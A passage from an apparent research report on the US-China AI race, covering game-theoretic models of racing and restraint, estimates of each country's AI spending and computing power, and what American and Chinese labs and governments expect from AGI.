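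Investors seem to respond to AI progress, but it is hard to say what they believe. In standard theory, expecting much faster growth or fearing extinction should raise interest rates, because both make saving less attractive. Yields fell instead. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may expect slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, but they also discuss explanations compatible with faster growth, such as AI gains going to wealthy households that buy safe assets. Yields also appear to have started moving before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Anyone looking for a Chinese spending response to American breakthroughs would face the same problems, since one response can have several explanations and news can leak before its official date.

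What a country buys may be better evidence of when it expects the prize than how much it spends. An AI chip loses its competitive value quickly, while a power line or a domestic chip industry can last for decades. If chips lose a quarter of their usefulness each year, 24 percent remains after five years and only 1 percent after sixteen. If a power network loses 3 percent a year, 61 percent remains after sixteen years. A country that expected a large prize in sixteen years would therefore have little reason to buy chips for it now, but good reason to invest in power, training and factories. A country that wanted small gains immediately would buy equipment it could use right away. Purchases are imperfect evidence of these expectations, since chips also earn money today and power networks are useful without AGI.

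### RAND's repeated game

Abraham and colleagues treat time differently, by having two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them eventually develops AGI. Unlike in the formulas above, A here stands for what the country that comes first receives, and B for what the country that comes second receives.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the baseline country's chance drops below one half, to x. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c when AGI arrives, to represent the added risk of catastrophe.

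When the countries choose only once, the outcome depends on whether a country's gain from accelerating while its rival does not, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c. If it is, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline pace. If the gain is smaller than c, both staying at baseline and both accelerating are equilibria.

The repeated version adds a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. In that case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play again. Each receives C if both are at baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it receives F and the other receives E. For countries that pick a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

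((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

We can multiply both sides by p/(1 − p), which is the expected number of rounds without AGI. The condition then compares a one-off gain from accelerating, minus the loss from risk, with the interim returns that accelerating gives up over those rounds. A country expects to collect interim returns four times if p is 0.8 and nineteen times if p is 0.95.

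The payoffs A and B are the same in whichever round AGI arrives, so a later date does not shrink the prize as it does in the discounting formulas, but it does make everything that happens before the prize more important. Accelerating changes only who is likely to be first and what the countries earn in the meantime. It does not bring AGI forward, because p is fixed.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that react to each other's past choices. Both start at baseline, and if either accelerates, both accelerate permanently. This threat can sustain restraint if p is high enough and C is greater than D, because a country that accelerates loses the better interim returns for a long time.

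### A case where only one side accelerates

In RAND's game, both countries have the same A, B and p. This reference extends the game by letting A − B and p differ between the countries, and the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the United States puts A at 100 and B at 0, and thinks AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving each year, so its p is 0.8. China puts A at 80 and B at 50, because it expects to adopt most of what the winner builds, and thinks the yearly chance is one in twenty, so its p is 0.95. They agree that x is 0.3 and c is 10. They also agree that a country earns 3 a year at the baseline pace (C and E in RAND's notation) and 2 a year at the accelerated pace (D and F), whatever its rival does. Accelerating earns less because it takes engineers and computing power away from current products.

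Each cell gives the American payoff and then the Chinese one, calculated from each country's own beliefs.

| | China at baseline | China accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States at baseline** | 62, 122 | 32, 99 |
| **United States accelerates** | 68, 106 | 48, 93 |

The United States does better by accelerating, whether China stays at baseline (68 to 62) or accelerates (48 to 32). China does better by staying at baseline, whatever the United States does (122 to 99 or 106 to 93). In the only equilibrium, the United States accelerates and China stays at baseline.

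China's choice is easiest to understand when the United States is already accelerating, because China then faces the same risk whether or not it accelerates too. Accelerating would raise China's chance of being first from 30 to 50 percent. China values first place 30 more than second, so that increase is worth 6. Accelerating would also reduce China's payoff by 1 a year for an expected nineteen years.

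In this example, China holds back only because it differs from the United States in both beliefs. If it kept its own payoffs but adopted the American p, it would give up only 4 in interim returns to gain 6, and would accelerate. If it kept its own p but valued first place over second at 100, as the United States does, it would give up 19 to gain 20, and would narrowly choose to accelerate. The choice depends only on the ratio of A − B to the expected number of rounds, so, as with spending, an observer who saw China hold back could not tell whether it expected a later date or a smaller advantage from being first.

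This result depends on acceleration being costly until AGI arrives. If frontier models earned enough that accelerating also brought higher annual profits, both of China's reasons would support accelerating, and expecting AGI later would strengthen the case for it.

Unequal beliefs also change the prospects for restraint. If the risk cost were above 16 instead of 10, the United States would prefer baseline as long as China stayed there. China stays there anyway, so mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium, whereas identical countries also have a second, worse one. At a risk cost of 10, China cannot deter the United States by threatening to accelerate too. Carrying out the threat would leave China with 93 instead of 106, so the United States has no reason to believe it. The threat works in RAND's version because a country there would rather accelerate once its rival has.

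Roussel and colleagues also find a case in which one state races and the other pauses, but for a different reason. In their model, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. If China is behind, the model predicts that the US pauses and China races, which is the opposite of the example above.

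### The fear of being second

Waiting is normally valuable when an investment is risky and irreversible, because more information may arrive. A rival can destroy that value by moving first. Economists use the term "preemption" for moving early to avoid this. Here it means deploying a technology before the rival does, not the military strikes that Root models.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, David Tan compares the payoffs of the side that deploys AGI and the side that is beaten to it. With probability π the AGI is safe. The leader then gets most of its value and the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both suffer the same ruin. Only the leader pays the cost of deployment, I. Because ruin costs both sides the same amount, it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead once AGI is worth more than

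I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an even chance of being safe, ruin causes a loss of 100, and the follower gets no share of the prize. A player then prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 120. If AGI is worth 60, leading loses 30 on average and following loses 50, so each side deploys at an expected loss to avoid coming second. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from ruin widens it, because deployment then breaks even at 220 while leading still becomes preferable at 20.

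Tan allows for one kind of differing belief. Each side may think its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, which makes it more eager to go first. In the example, if each side gave its own AGI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, it would prefer leading to following as long as AGI had any value, instead of only when that value was above 20.

The argument compares leading with following and omits the possibility that neither side deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, if firms observe each other perfectly, neither continues past a certain point. Once the risk is high enough, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If each firm learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster.

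Preemption also requires a period when both sides want to be first. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) defines the dangerous phase of such a game as the period when both players would gain more by leading than by following. A country that expects AGI to come late, or to be easy to copy, may not prefer to lead until long after its rival does.

Tan's payoffs can illustrate this if the two sides disagree about the follower's share. Suppose the United States still thinks the follower gets nothing, but China thinks it gets 40 percent. The value of AGI at which China stops preferring to follow then rises from 20 to 100. If the United States knows that China would rather follow between those values, it can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. The range in which the United States deploys at an expected loss shrinks from 20–120 to 100–120. China's range becomes 100–200.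 Its upper end is higher because a leader that expects to share the value needs AGI to be worth more before deployment breaks even.

A late Chinese date would have a similar effect. In Tan's discussion, a leader who can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy goes back to judging deployment on its merits. But if a country that expected AGI late suddenly learns that its rival is close, Tan expects it to be tempted to rush out an unsafe system of its own.

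### Waiting and copying

A player who expects the prize late can save its money now and catch up later. Whether this works depends on how far it falls behind. In Gan's calibration, computing capacity doubles every six months whatever a lab does, so halving the share of computing power that goes to research delays the end of the period of rapid progress only from 18 months to about 22. A country that started slowly would therefore lose little time, provided its capacity kept growing.

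Older work on patents is less reassuring. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* found that under some conditions even a tiny head start lets one firm shut out its rivals. The outcome depends on whether the firm further from discovery can jump ahead instead of just catching up. It can if research proceeds in several stages, and competition then continues. A country that plans to join the AI race late is therefore betting that the research will have new stages at which it can overtake the leader.

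China could also plan never to lead and instead copy the winner. Reinganum's model includes a reward for imitators, and the larger that reward is, the less every firm invests at every moment before the final date. But firms keep investing even when copying is rewarded as much as discovering, because their rivals might all fail before the final date and leave nothing to copy. This suggests that if China doubts AGI will arrive, it also has to doubt that there will be an American AGI to copy. An application-focused country can accept the risk of having nothing to copy more easily, because its main gains don't depend on AGI.

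Easy copying would change American behaviour as well. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace they would choose together. Real publication has delays and gaps, so copying between countries would weaken the race less than immediate publication does in the model.

### What each side expects and what happens

High and Low cannot both be right about the date, so at least one side will gain more or less than it expects. In the opening example, with dates of five and sixteen years, High spends 16.9 and Low spends 5.6 whichever date is right. The gains in the table are averages in present value, after subtracting spending.

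| | High's gain | Low's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each expects | 50.6 | 1.9 |
| If the prize comes in 5 years | 50.6 | 16.9 |
| If the prize comes in 16 years | 5.6 | 1.9 |

The two sides' expectations add up to 52.5, but the true total is 67.5 if the prize comes early and 7.5 if it comes late. An analyst who wants to know whether the race is worth running has to choose a date instead of adding up the players' expectations.

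Low, which expects the prize late, loses 12 if it is wrong, while High, which expects it early, loses 4. Low loses more because more is at stake when the prize is near. If the prize comes early, Low gets 16.9 but could have got 28.9 against the same effort from High had it expected the right date. If the prize comes late, High gets 5.6 but could have got 9.6. This comparison assumes that effort keeps its value until the prize comes. If High has spent its money on chips, they will be almost useless after sixteen years, and High will lose more. If Low has postponed all its effort, an early prize will be won before Low starts.

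Some of the disagreement will resolve over time. If AGI hasn't arrived by year six, someone who was certain it would come within five years was wrong, but someone who assumed a constant yearly chance can reasonably blame bad luck and keep the same view. Most people are probably unsure which yearly chance is right. A planner who gives equal weight to median waits of five and twenty years, and then sees ten years pass without AGI, should cut the weight on the shorter wait from 50 percent to about 26 percent. The two countries could therefore still disagree after a decade of evidence.

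## What each country invests, and in what units

The sums that High and Low spent were invented. Applying the same models to the United States and China requires knowing what each country spends on AI and how much computing power that money buys. Published estimates of the gap differ widely, and they mostly count different things. American spending is estimated at about four to twenty-three times Chinese spending, but American data centres have only about twice the capacity of Chinese ones. The ratios below are this report's calculations from published figures, except where a source gives its own ratio.

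### Rhodium's estimate for 2026

In *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), the research firm Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI capex to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, up 103 percent from 2025. Rhodium compares this with about $800 billion of US data-centre investment, which is 5.8 times as much. It expects Chinese capex to grow another 39 percent in 2027, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion).

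The Chinese figure is based on a survey of 13 firms: the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the equipment maker Huawei, three state telecom operators, the AI labs Zhipu and MiniMax, and four data-centre operators. Rhodium describes all 13 as publicly listed, although Huawei's shares do not trade on any exchange.

The list omits TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls the largest Chinese spender. But the 932 billion yuan almost certainly includes ByteDance, because Rhodium says the company's enlarged capex plan contributes more than any other to this year's growth.

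ByteDance's share of the total is harder to determine. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company planned to spend $23 billion in 2026. The following May, Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) reported an increase, and GMT Eight's *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* (2026) gives the new total as more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. Later that month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering a much higher figure.

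Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If they spend as much again in the second half, Rhodium's total leaves 516 billion yuan for all the other firms. If ByteDance accounted for $70 billion of that, or about 470 billion yuan, less than 50 billion yuan would remain for Huawei, three national telecom operators and six smaller firms, so Rhodium probably used a lower figure for ByteDance. If Rhodium instead left ByteDance out, adding it would raise Chinese capex to between $169 billion and $209 billion, and the ratio of US to Chinese capex would fall to between 4.7 and 3.8.

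The survey also misses many data-centre operators. It covers four, and Everlyn and colleagues found that two of them, GDS and VNET, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed from 2024 onwards. Several of the largest operators have never been listed on a stock exchange. The true Chinese total is therefore probably somewhat higher than Rhodium's.

### Other counts of money

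According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of a September report by the rating agency Moody's, the six largest American hyperscalers (firms that run very large cloud data centres) will spend over $785 billion in 2026, against $140–165 billion for China's leading technology companies. Moody's counts all capital spending, so its American total includes things like Amazon's warehouses.

Goldman Sachs finds a wider gap. Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, a Chinese summary of the bank's comparison, gives more than $750 billion for five American hyperscalers and $100 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. All three comparisons have similar American totals. They differ mostly on China, partly because they count different numbers of Chinese firms. Goldman's four leave out Huawei and the telecom operators.

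Forecasts and plans can change, so we can check them against what firms have already spent. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu reported capex of 132 billion yuan, or about $20 billion. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported $108 billion. The US total is 5.5 times the Chinese one, which is close to Rhodium's ratio, but the US total excludes Amazon and the Chinese total excludes ByteDance.

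Reported capex can leave out a lot of AI spending. Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments that quarter, which it recorded under operating cash flow instead of capex. If those payments count as Chinese investment, the quarterly ratio drops from 5.5 to about 4.

The ratio of US to Chinese investment is much larger for private investment, the money that investors put into AI companies. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China in 2025. This measure suits a comparison of start-up funding but not a race model, because it leaves out what Alibaba or Tencent spends from its own profits and most of what the Chinese state spends.

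The last money figure in the table comes from the Bank of Finland's research institute (BOFIT, 2026), which cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American firms invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese firms did in 2025.

| Source | Year and coverage | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhodium Group | 2026, US data-centre investment and Chinese AI capex | $800bn | $139bn | 5.8 |
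| Caixin Global, from Moody's | 2026, capex of six US firms and leading Chinese technology firms | over $785bn | $140–165bn | 4.8–5.6 |
| Wallstreetcn, from Goldman Sachs | 2026, capex of five US and four Chinese firms | over $750bn | $100bn | 7.5 |
| Caixin Global, from company reports | Second quarter of 2026, capex of three firms on each side | $108bn | $20bn | 5.5 |
| BOFIT, from Rhodium | 2025, data-centre investment by firms | not given | not given | about 10 |
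| Stan | 2025, private investment in AI | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 |

For a race model, a reasonable central estimate is that the US spends about six times as much as China on AI in 2026, with a range of four to seven and a half times.

### Computing power and capacity

The research group Epoch AI estimates each country's AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report from Taipei, gives Epoch's October figures. American owners have acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China has about 10 percent. The article wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, but the American share fits the estimate Epoch published in April, which put five American hyperscalers alone at 71 percent.

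In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. Between a single leading lab on each side, the ratio is about 3.5 to one. The national ratio is larger partly because the United States has more big developers. A model that treats each country as one decision-maker uses the national ratio, which assumes that American labs could combine their computing power or at least share its benefits.

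Epoch's comparison of two individual sites gives a still larger gap. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026) describe the method in a condensed version. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs and used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Epoch's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to infer which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

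Only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites on a list of about 60 of the world's largest AI data centres. Large sites matter for training the biggest models, but this comparison is weak evidence of national totals because China could own many smaller sites.

Estimates of chip production give the largest ratios between the two countries. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia makes roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States in 2026. Both figures overstate the gap in the computing power available to the two countries, because Chinese firms also buy, rent and smuggle Nvidia chips.

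Data-centre capacity, measured by the electric power that the buildings can supply to computers, gives much smaller ratios.

| Source | Date and coverage | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 何, from Epoch AI | AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% of world | 10% of world | 7.2 |
| Parrack | 2026, national AI computing power | not given | not given | about 9 |
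| Cottier | November 2026, Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 1.1m H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 14 |
| Wallstreetcn, from Goldman Sachs | Mid-2025, data-centre capacity | 100 (index) | 60 | 1.7 |
| Caixin Global, from the International Energy Agency | End of 2025, data-centre capacity | 52 GW | 28 GW | 1.9 |
| Everlyn and colleagues | End of 2026, data-centre capacity | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 2.3 |

Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan giving a similar ratio, with China holding 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 percent. Wu seems to be counting ordinary computing as well as AI. Even the power figures for China are uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15, and their own figure for the end of 2026 is lower than the energy agency's for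 a year earlier.

### From spending to effort

A race model also needs a figure for effort, and capacity figures are not a reliable measure of it. China's data-centre industry grew up serving many small customers, and it now has empty space in old buildings but too little space for AI. Building counts can also mislead. At Horinger, one of the three zones has nearly the same buildings as the other two but far fewer cooling towers. AI servers can draw more than ten times as much power for their size as typical ones, so Cottier and Bye concluded that this zone probably holds no powerful AI chips and left it out.

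Capacity also reflects decades of building, while capex covers only one year's additions, so a country that spends little this year can still have many data centres.

Land and construction are cheaper in China, and developers there routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year. Goldman Sachs gives the lower costs as one of two reasons why Chinese capex looks low relative to Chinese capacity. But these savings don't apply to chips, which take a large share of the money. ByteDance's original plan for 2026 set aside 85 billion yuan for AI processors, about half of the $23 billion total.

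However, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but 10 percent by performance, so the average chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere. Huawei's 910C, the main chip at Horinger, is equal to about 0.76 of an H100. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each equal to about 2.5 H100s, so a firm would need more than three 910Cs to replace one.

Goldman's second reason is state funding. China plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in its computing network between 2026 and 2030, or about $60 billion a year if it spreads the money evenly. Adding the full $60 billion to Rhodium's total for 2026 would lower that year's ratio from 5.8 to about 4. But this would count some money twice, because the state telecom operators in Rhodium's sample will presumably carry out part of the plan. State telecom operators still own a third of China's data-centre capacity, by Everlyn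 and colleagues' count.

Leases in both countries make their investment harder to compare. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-centre space, so its capex leaves out most of the buildings it uses. Six large American firms have about $1.2 trillion of lease commitments, of which more than $820 billion is for leases that have not yet begun.

Renting abroad creates a bigger problem. When a Chinese firm rents chips from an American cloud company, the chips appear in the American company's capex, so American spending figures can include Chinese effort. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts such remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The later figure may be too high, since the US government moved in November to restrict these rentals.

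Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. It says this would be about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Remote access would then raise that total by half, and Epoch's ratio of 7.2 would fall to about 5. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also stresses how uncertain any Chinese total is.

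Dividing the ratio of computing power by the ratio of spending gives a rough relative price of effort. If the United States spends 5.8 times as much as China and has between 7.2 and 9 times the computing power, a dollar of Chinese spending buys between a fifth and a third less computing power than a dollar of American spending. This disadvantage disappears when remote access is included. The calculation also compares one year's spending with several years' chips, so it is only a guide to plausible values.

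### The change from 2025 to 2027

Researchers can test a model fitted to one year's ratio against another year's if both years use the same definitions. Rhodium's growth rates imply Chinese capex of about 459 billion yuan in 2025, or $68 billion at this year's exchange rate, close to the $65 billion that Moody's reports. Moody's expects total capex for its six US firms to approach $1 trillion in 2027.

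| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese capex, Rhodium series | $68bn | $139bn | $193bn |
| Chinese capex, Moody's series | $65bn | $140–165bn | $140–165bn |
| US capex, Moody's series | not given | over $785bn | nearly $1,000bn |
| Ratio using Rhodium's Chinese series | not given | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Ratio using Moody's Chinese series | not given | 4.8–5.6 | 6.1–7.1 |

The gap narrows slightly in 2027 on one Chinese forecast and widens on the other, so even the direction of change is uncertain.

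The tenfold estimate for 2025 must use a narrower definition of Chinese investment, or a broader one of American investment, than Rhodium's current definitions. Ten times China's $68 billion is $680 billion, which would mean that American investment grew by less than a fifth in 2026. SiliconANGLE put the big American firms' spending on data centres in 2025 at just over $300 billion. The tenfold estimate therefore can't be compared with Rhodium's 2026 figures to show that China closed much of the gap within a year. On Rhodium's definitions, the ratio of American to Chinese investment fell between 2025 and 2026 only if American investment in 2025 was above about $394 billion.

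The United States acquired 78 percent of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent since 2022. Chinese spending can double while the American share of computing power rises, especially if the extra Chinese money goes on weaker chips or arrives late in the year. The energy agency expects data-centre capacity to reach 67 GW in China and 100 GW in the United States by 2030. The ratio of American to Chinese capacity would fall from 1.9 to 1.5, while the gap would grow from 24 to 33 GW.

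### How much of the spending is for AGI

The same chips can train frontier models or answer customers' questions, so capex figures combine spending on both. The best evidence on the split is how developers use their chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and development, which includes training, and about half for inference, which means running finished models for users. Research and development took a larger share in 2024.

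Research did not shrink when its share fell, because OpenAI's total capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. Half of the 2025 capacity is more than twice OpenAI's entire 2024 capacity and more than two fifths of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents implied for all of China.

Research is still an imperfect proxy for AGI investment, and a poor one. Some research improves current products, and some inference supports research, since labs now use their own models to run experiments. OpenAI is also unusually focused on AGI. Much of what Amazon and Microsoft build serves cloud customers' ordinary business needs, so applying OpenAI's research share of one half to all American capex would probably overstate the share that goes to AGI.

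The evidence for China is less direct. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, and GMT Eight links the firm's spending to consumer AI, advertising, recommendations and cloud services. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* draws much the same contrast between American and Chinese aims as JPMorganChase and CSIS do, but names DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions. This evidence covers what firms say they want and doesn't show how they divide their budgets.

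To divide a firm's budget by motive, we would need to know what the firm would stop buying if it became certain that AGI was impossible. A cloud company whose managers had believed in AGI might still buy every chip if it had enough paying customers. A company that served customers mainly to fund its research would cut back sharply.

The US lead over China in spending on AGI and on applications depends heavily on the share of each country's spending assumed to be for AGI. If half of American spending and a quarter of Chinese spending is for AGI, then on Rhodium's totals the United States outspends China by 11.5 to one on AGI and 3.8 to one on applications. If the shares are instead a quarter for the United States and half for China, the ratios are 2.9 to one on AGI and 8.6 to one on applications.

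The right investment ratio for a race model depends on what the players compete for. If computing power helps a country win whatever prize it seeks, the model should use total spending, however each country divides it. If the contest is for AGI alone, the model should exclude chips that a country would have bought anyway to serve its customers, and the ratio could be half or twice the capex ratio.

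## What each country expects from AI

To predict spending from beliefs, a race model needs a prize, a date and a discount rate for each country. No government or company has published all three. The available evidence consists of speeches, plans, surveys and share prices, which come from people with very different influence over spending. A US president, for example, doesn't set Microsoft's budget. So it makes sense to look at laboratories, governments, researchers and investors separately before choosing numbers for a whole country.

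### American laboratories

The dominant working theory among the leading American laboratories is that AGI will come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and each generation of models helps build the next (Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants AI to build its own successor in 2028, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher in March of that year. A Chinese technology site reported in September that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the company's GPT-6 Astra model as reaching the threshold of AGI (虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026)).

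These statements date different events, and none gives quite the date a race model needs, which is when having won starts to be worth more than having lost. If Brockman is right, AGI is almost here, yet nobody has won a decisive prize. The case for an early prize depends on self-improvement. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) summarises the argument that the first country or company to achieve it would gain a lead nobody else could close. Someone who accepts this should treat OpenAI's date of March 2028, about fifteen months away, as roughly the date of the prize, but someone who thinks rivals would follow within months could accept OpenAI's date and still expect the prize to be late or small.

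虎嗅网 reports that forecasts for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, range from three to ten years, and it attributes the disagreement to technical bottlenecks. It divides self-improvement into five levels of autonomy and puts most current systems at the second or third. At the fifth, an AI could change how it improves itself. Reaching that level is difficult because models tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones and because research judgement is hard to automate.

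The laboratories also have an incentive to give early dates, which help them raise money. 虎嗅网 argues, more cynically, that warnings about powerful AI protect the companies that issue them, because only the largest companies can afford extensive safety reviews and they present stronger AI as the defence against dangerous AI. Heavy spending would be better evidence that the laboratories mean what they say, but using it here would be circular because the models are calibrated to that spending.

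### Chinese laboratories

Several Chinese founders have named AGI as their goal. In statements ChinaTalk collected in early 2025, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek called AGI the company's destination, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Others disagreed, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

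Alibaba took the founders' side that year. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the firm's ultimate goal and gave a rare indication of how large the gain might be. Wu said that AGI would have more than 80 percent of human capabilities and that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025 Wu gave a speech on superintelligence, which Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* reproduces in translation. Wu described AGI as inevitable and only the beginning. Without giving dates, Wu said AI would first learn from humans, then act on their behalf, and finally surpass them by improving itself.

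Afra saw the speech as a break with years of practical, cautious talk from large Chinese technology companies. ChinaTalk's editor, introducing Afra's essay, thought Wu seemed sincere but that the stock market explained more of the speech. Alibaba's shares had jumped on cloud growth and its spending plans, and investors everywhere were rewarding companies that promised a great deal from AI. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it would want customers to expect to need a lot of it.

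Chinese developers have since talked more openly about self-improvement. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's AI model, told a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year, Chow reports. In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a five-stage route to AI that improves itself, which CNA covers in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), calls self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warns that it could weaken human oversight. The post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very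 plain idea". In the same post, jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

Some Chinese laboratories were working on recursive self-improvement before they talked about it. According to Qian, a state-backed institute in Shanghai reported in 2025 that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese developers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement". Qian concludes that counting mentions of AGI in Chinese documents is a poor way to judge how hard Chinese laboratories are working to advance AI.

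Laboratories in the two countries differ more clearly on how AGI will arrive, and therefore on when. Many Chinese researchers think that human-level intelligence requires contact with the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AI to learn first from talking to people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from acting through robots. In Wu's last stage, AI must also learn from raw data about the physical world instead of human descriptions. Robots learn more slowly than software can rewrite software, and Qian expects this loop to take far longer to complete than the months some American executives talk about.

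Chinese researchers' belief that AGI will come late and depend on robots and factories may be partly a result of China's chip shortage. Chinese laboratories are badly placed if AGI depends mainly on computing power, but if it depends on robots and factories, they are well placed and have time to obtain better chips. Qian thinks that constraints and sincere conviction have probably shaped each other, and that American beliefs also suit what America already has. This complicates calibration because a race model treats beliefs as the cause of spending. If Chinese researchers expect AGI late because they can't buy enough chips, low investment is partly causing the belief.

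The contrast between an AGI-focused America and an application-focused China is weak among AI labs. American labs also sell applications, and OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve users. Several Chinese labs aim to build AGI.

### The two governments

President Trump has spoken about AI as a contest with a single winner. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). Taken literally, this means that nearly all of AI's value is in the prize for winning. Later that month, Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI and opposed working on it with China because the United States was "leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

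None of this includes a date or a sum of money. It also doesn't show that Trump expects what the laboratories expect. He compared warnings that AI could kill everyone to "hoaxes", while the laboratory leaders who predict the earliest AGI often take those warnings seriously. The government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", is weak evidence that he shares their expectations. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that official documents will use the term for AI in general, so it also covers customer-service chatbots. American policy supports assuming a large gap between winning and losing the race, but the early date for AGI comes from the laboratories.

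The explicit dates in China's main AI policy are for adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan for spreading AI through the economy. Its targets are over 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027, over 90 percent by 2030, and an "intelligent society" by 2035. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, noted that the document doesn't mention AGI as the source of these changes. In the passage Afra quotes, Sheehan describes a plan to use roughly today's AI for the party's economic, social and political goals.

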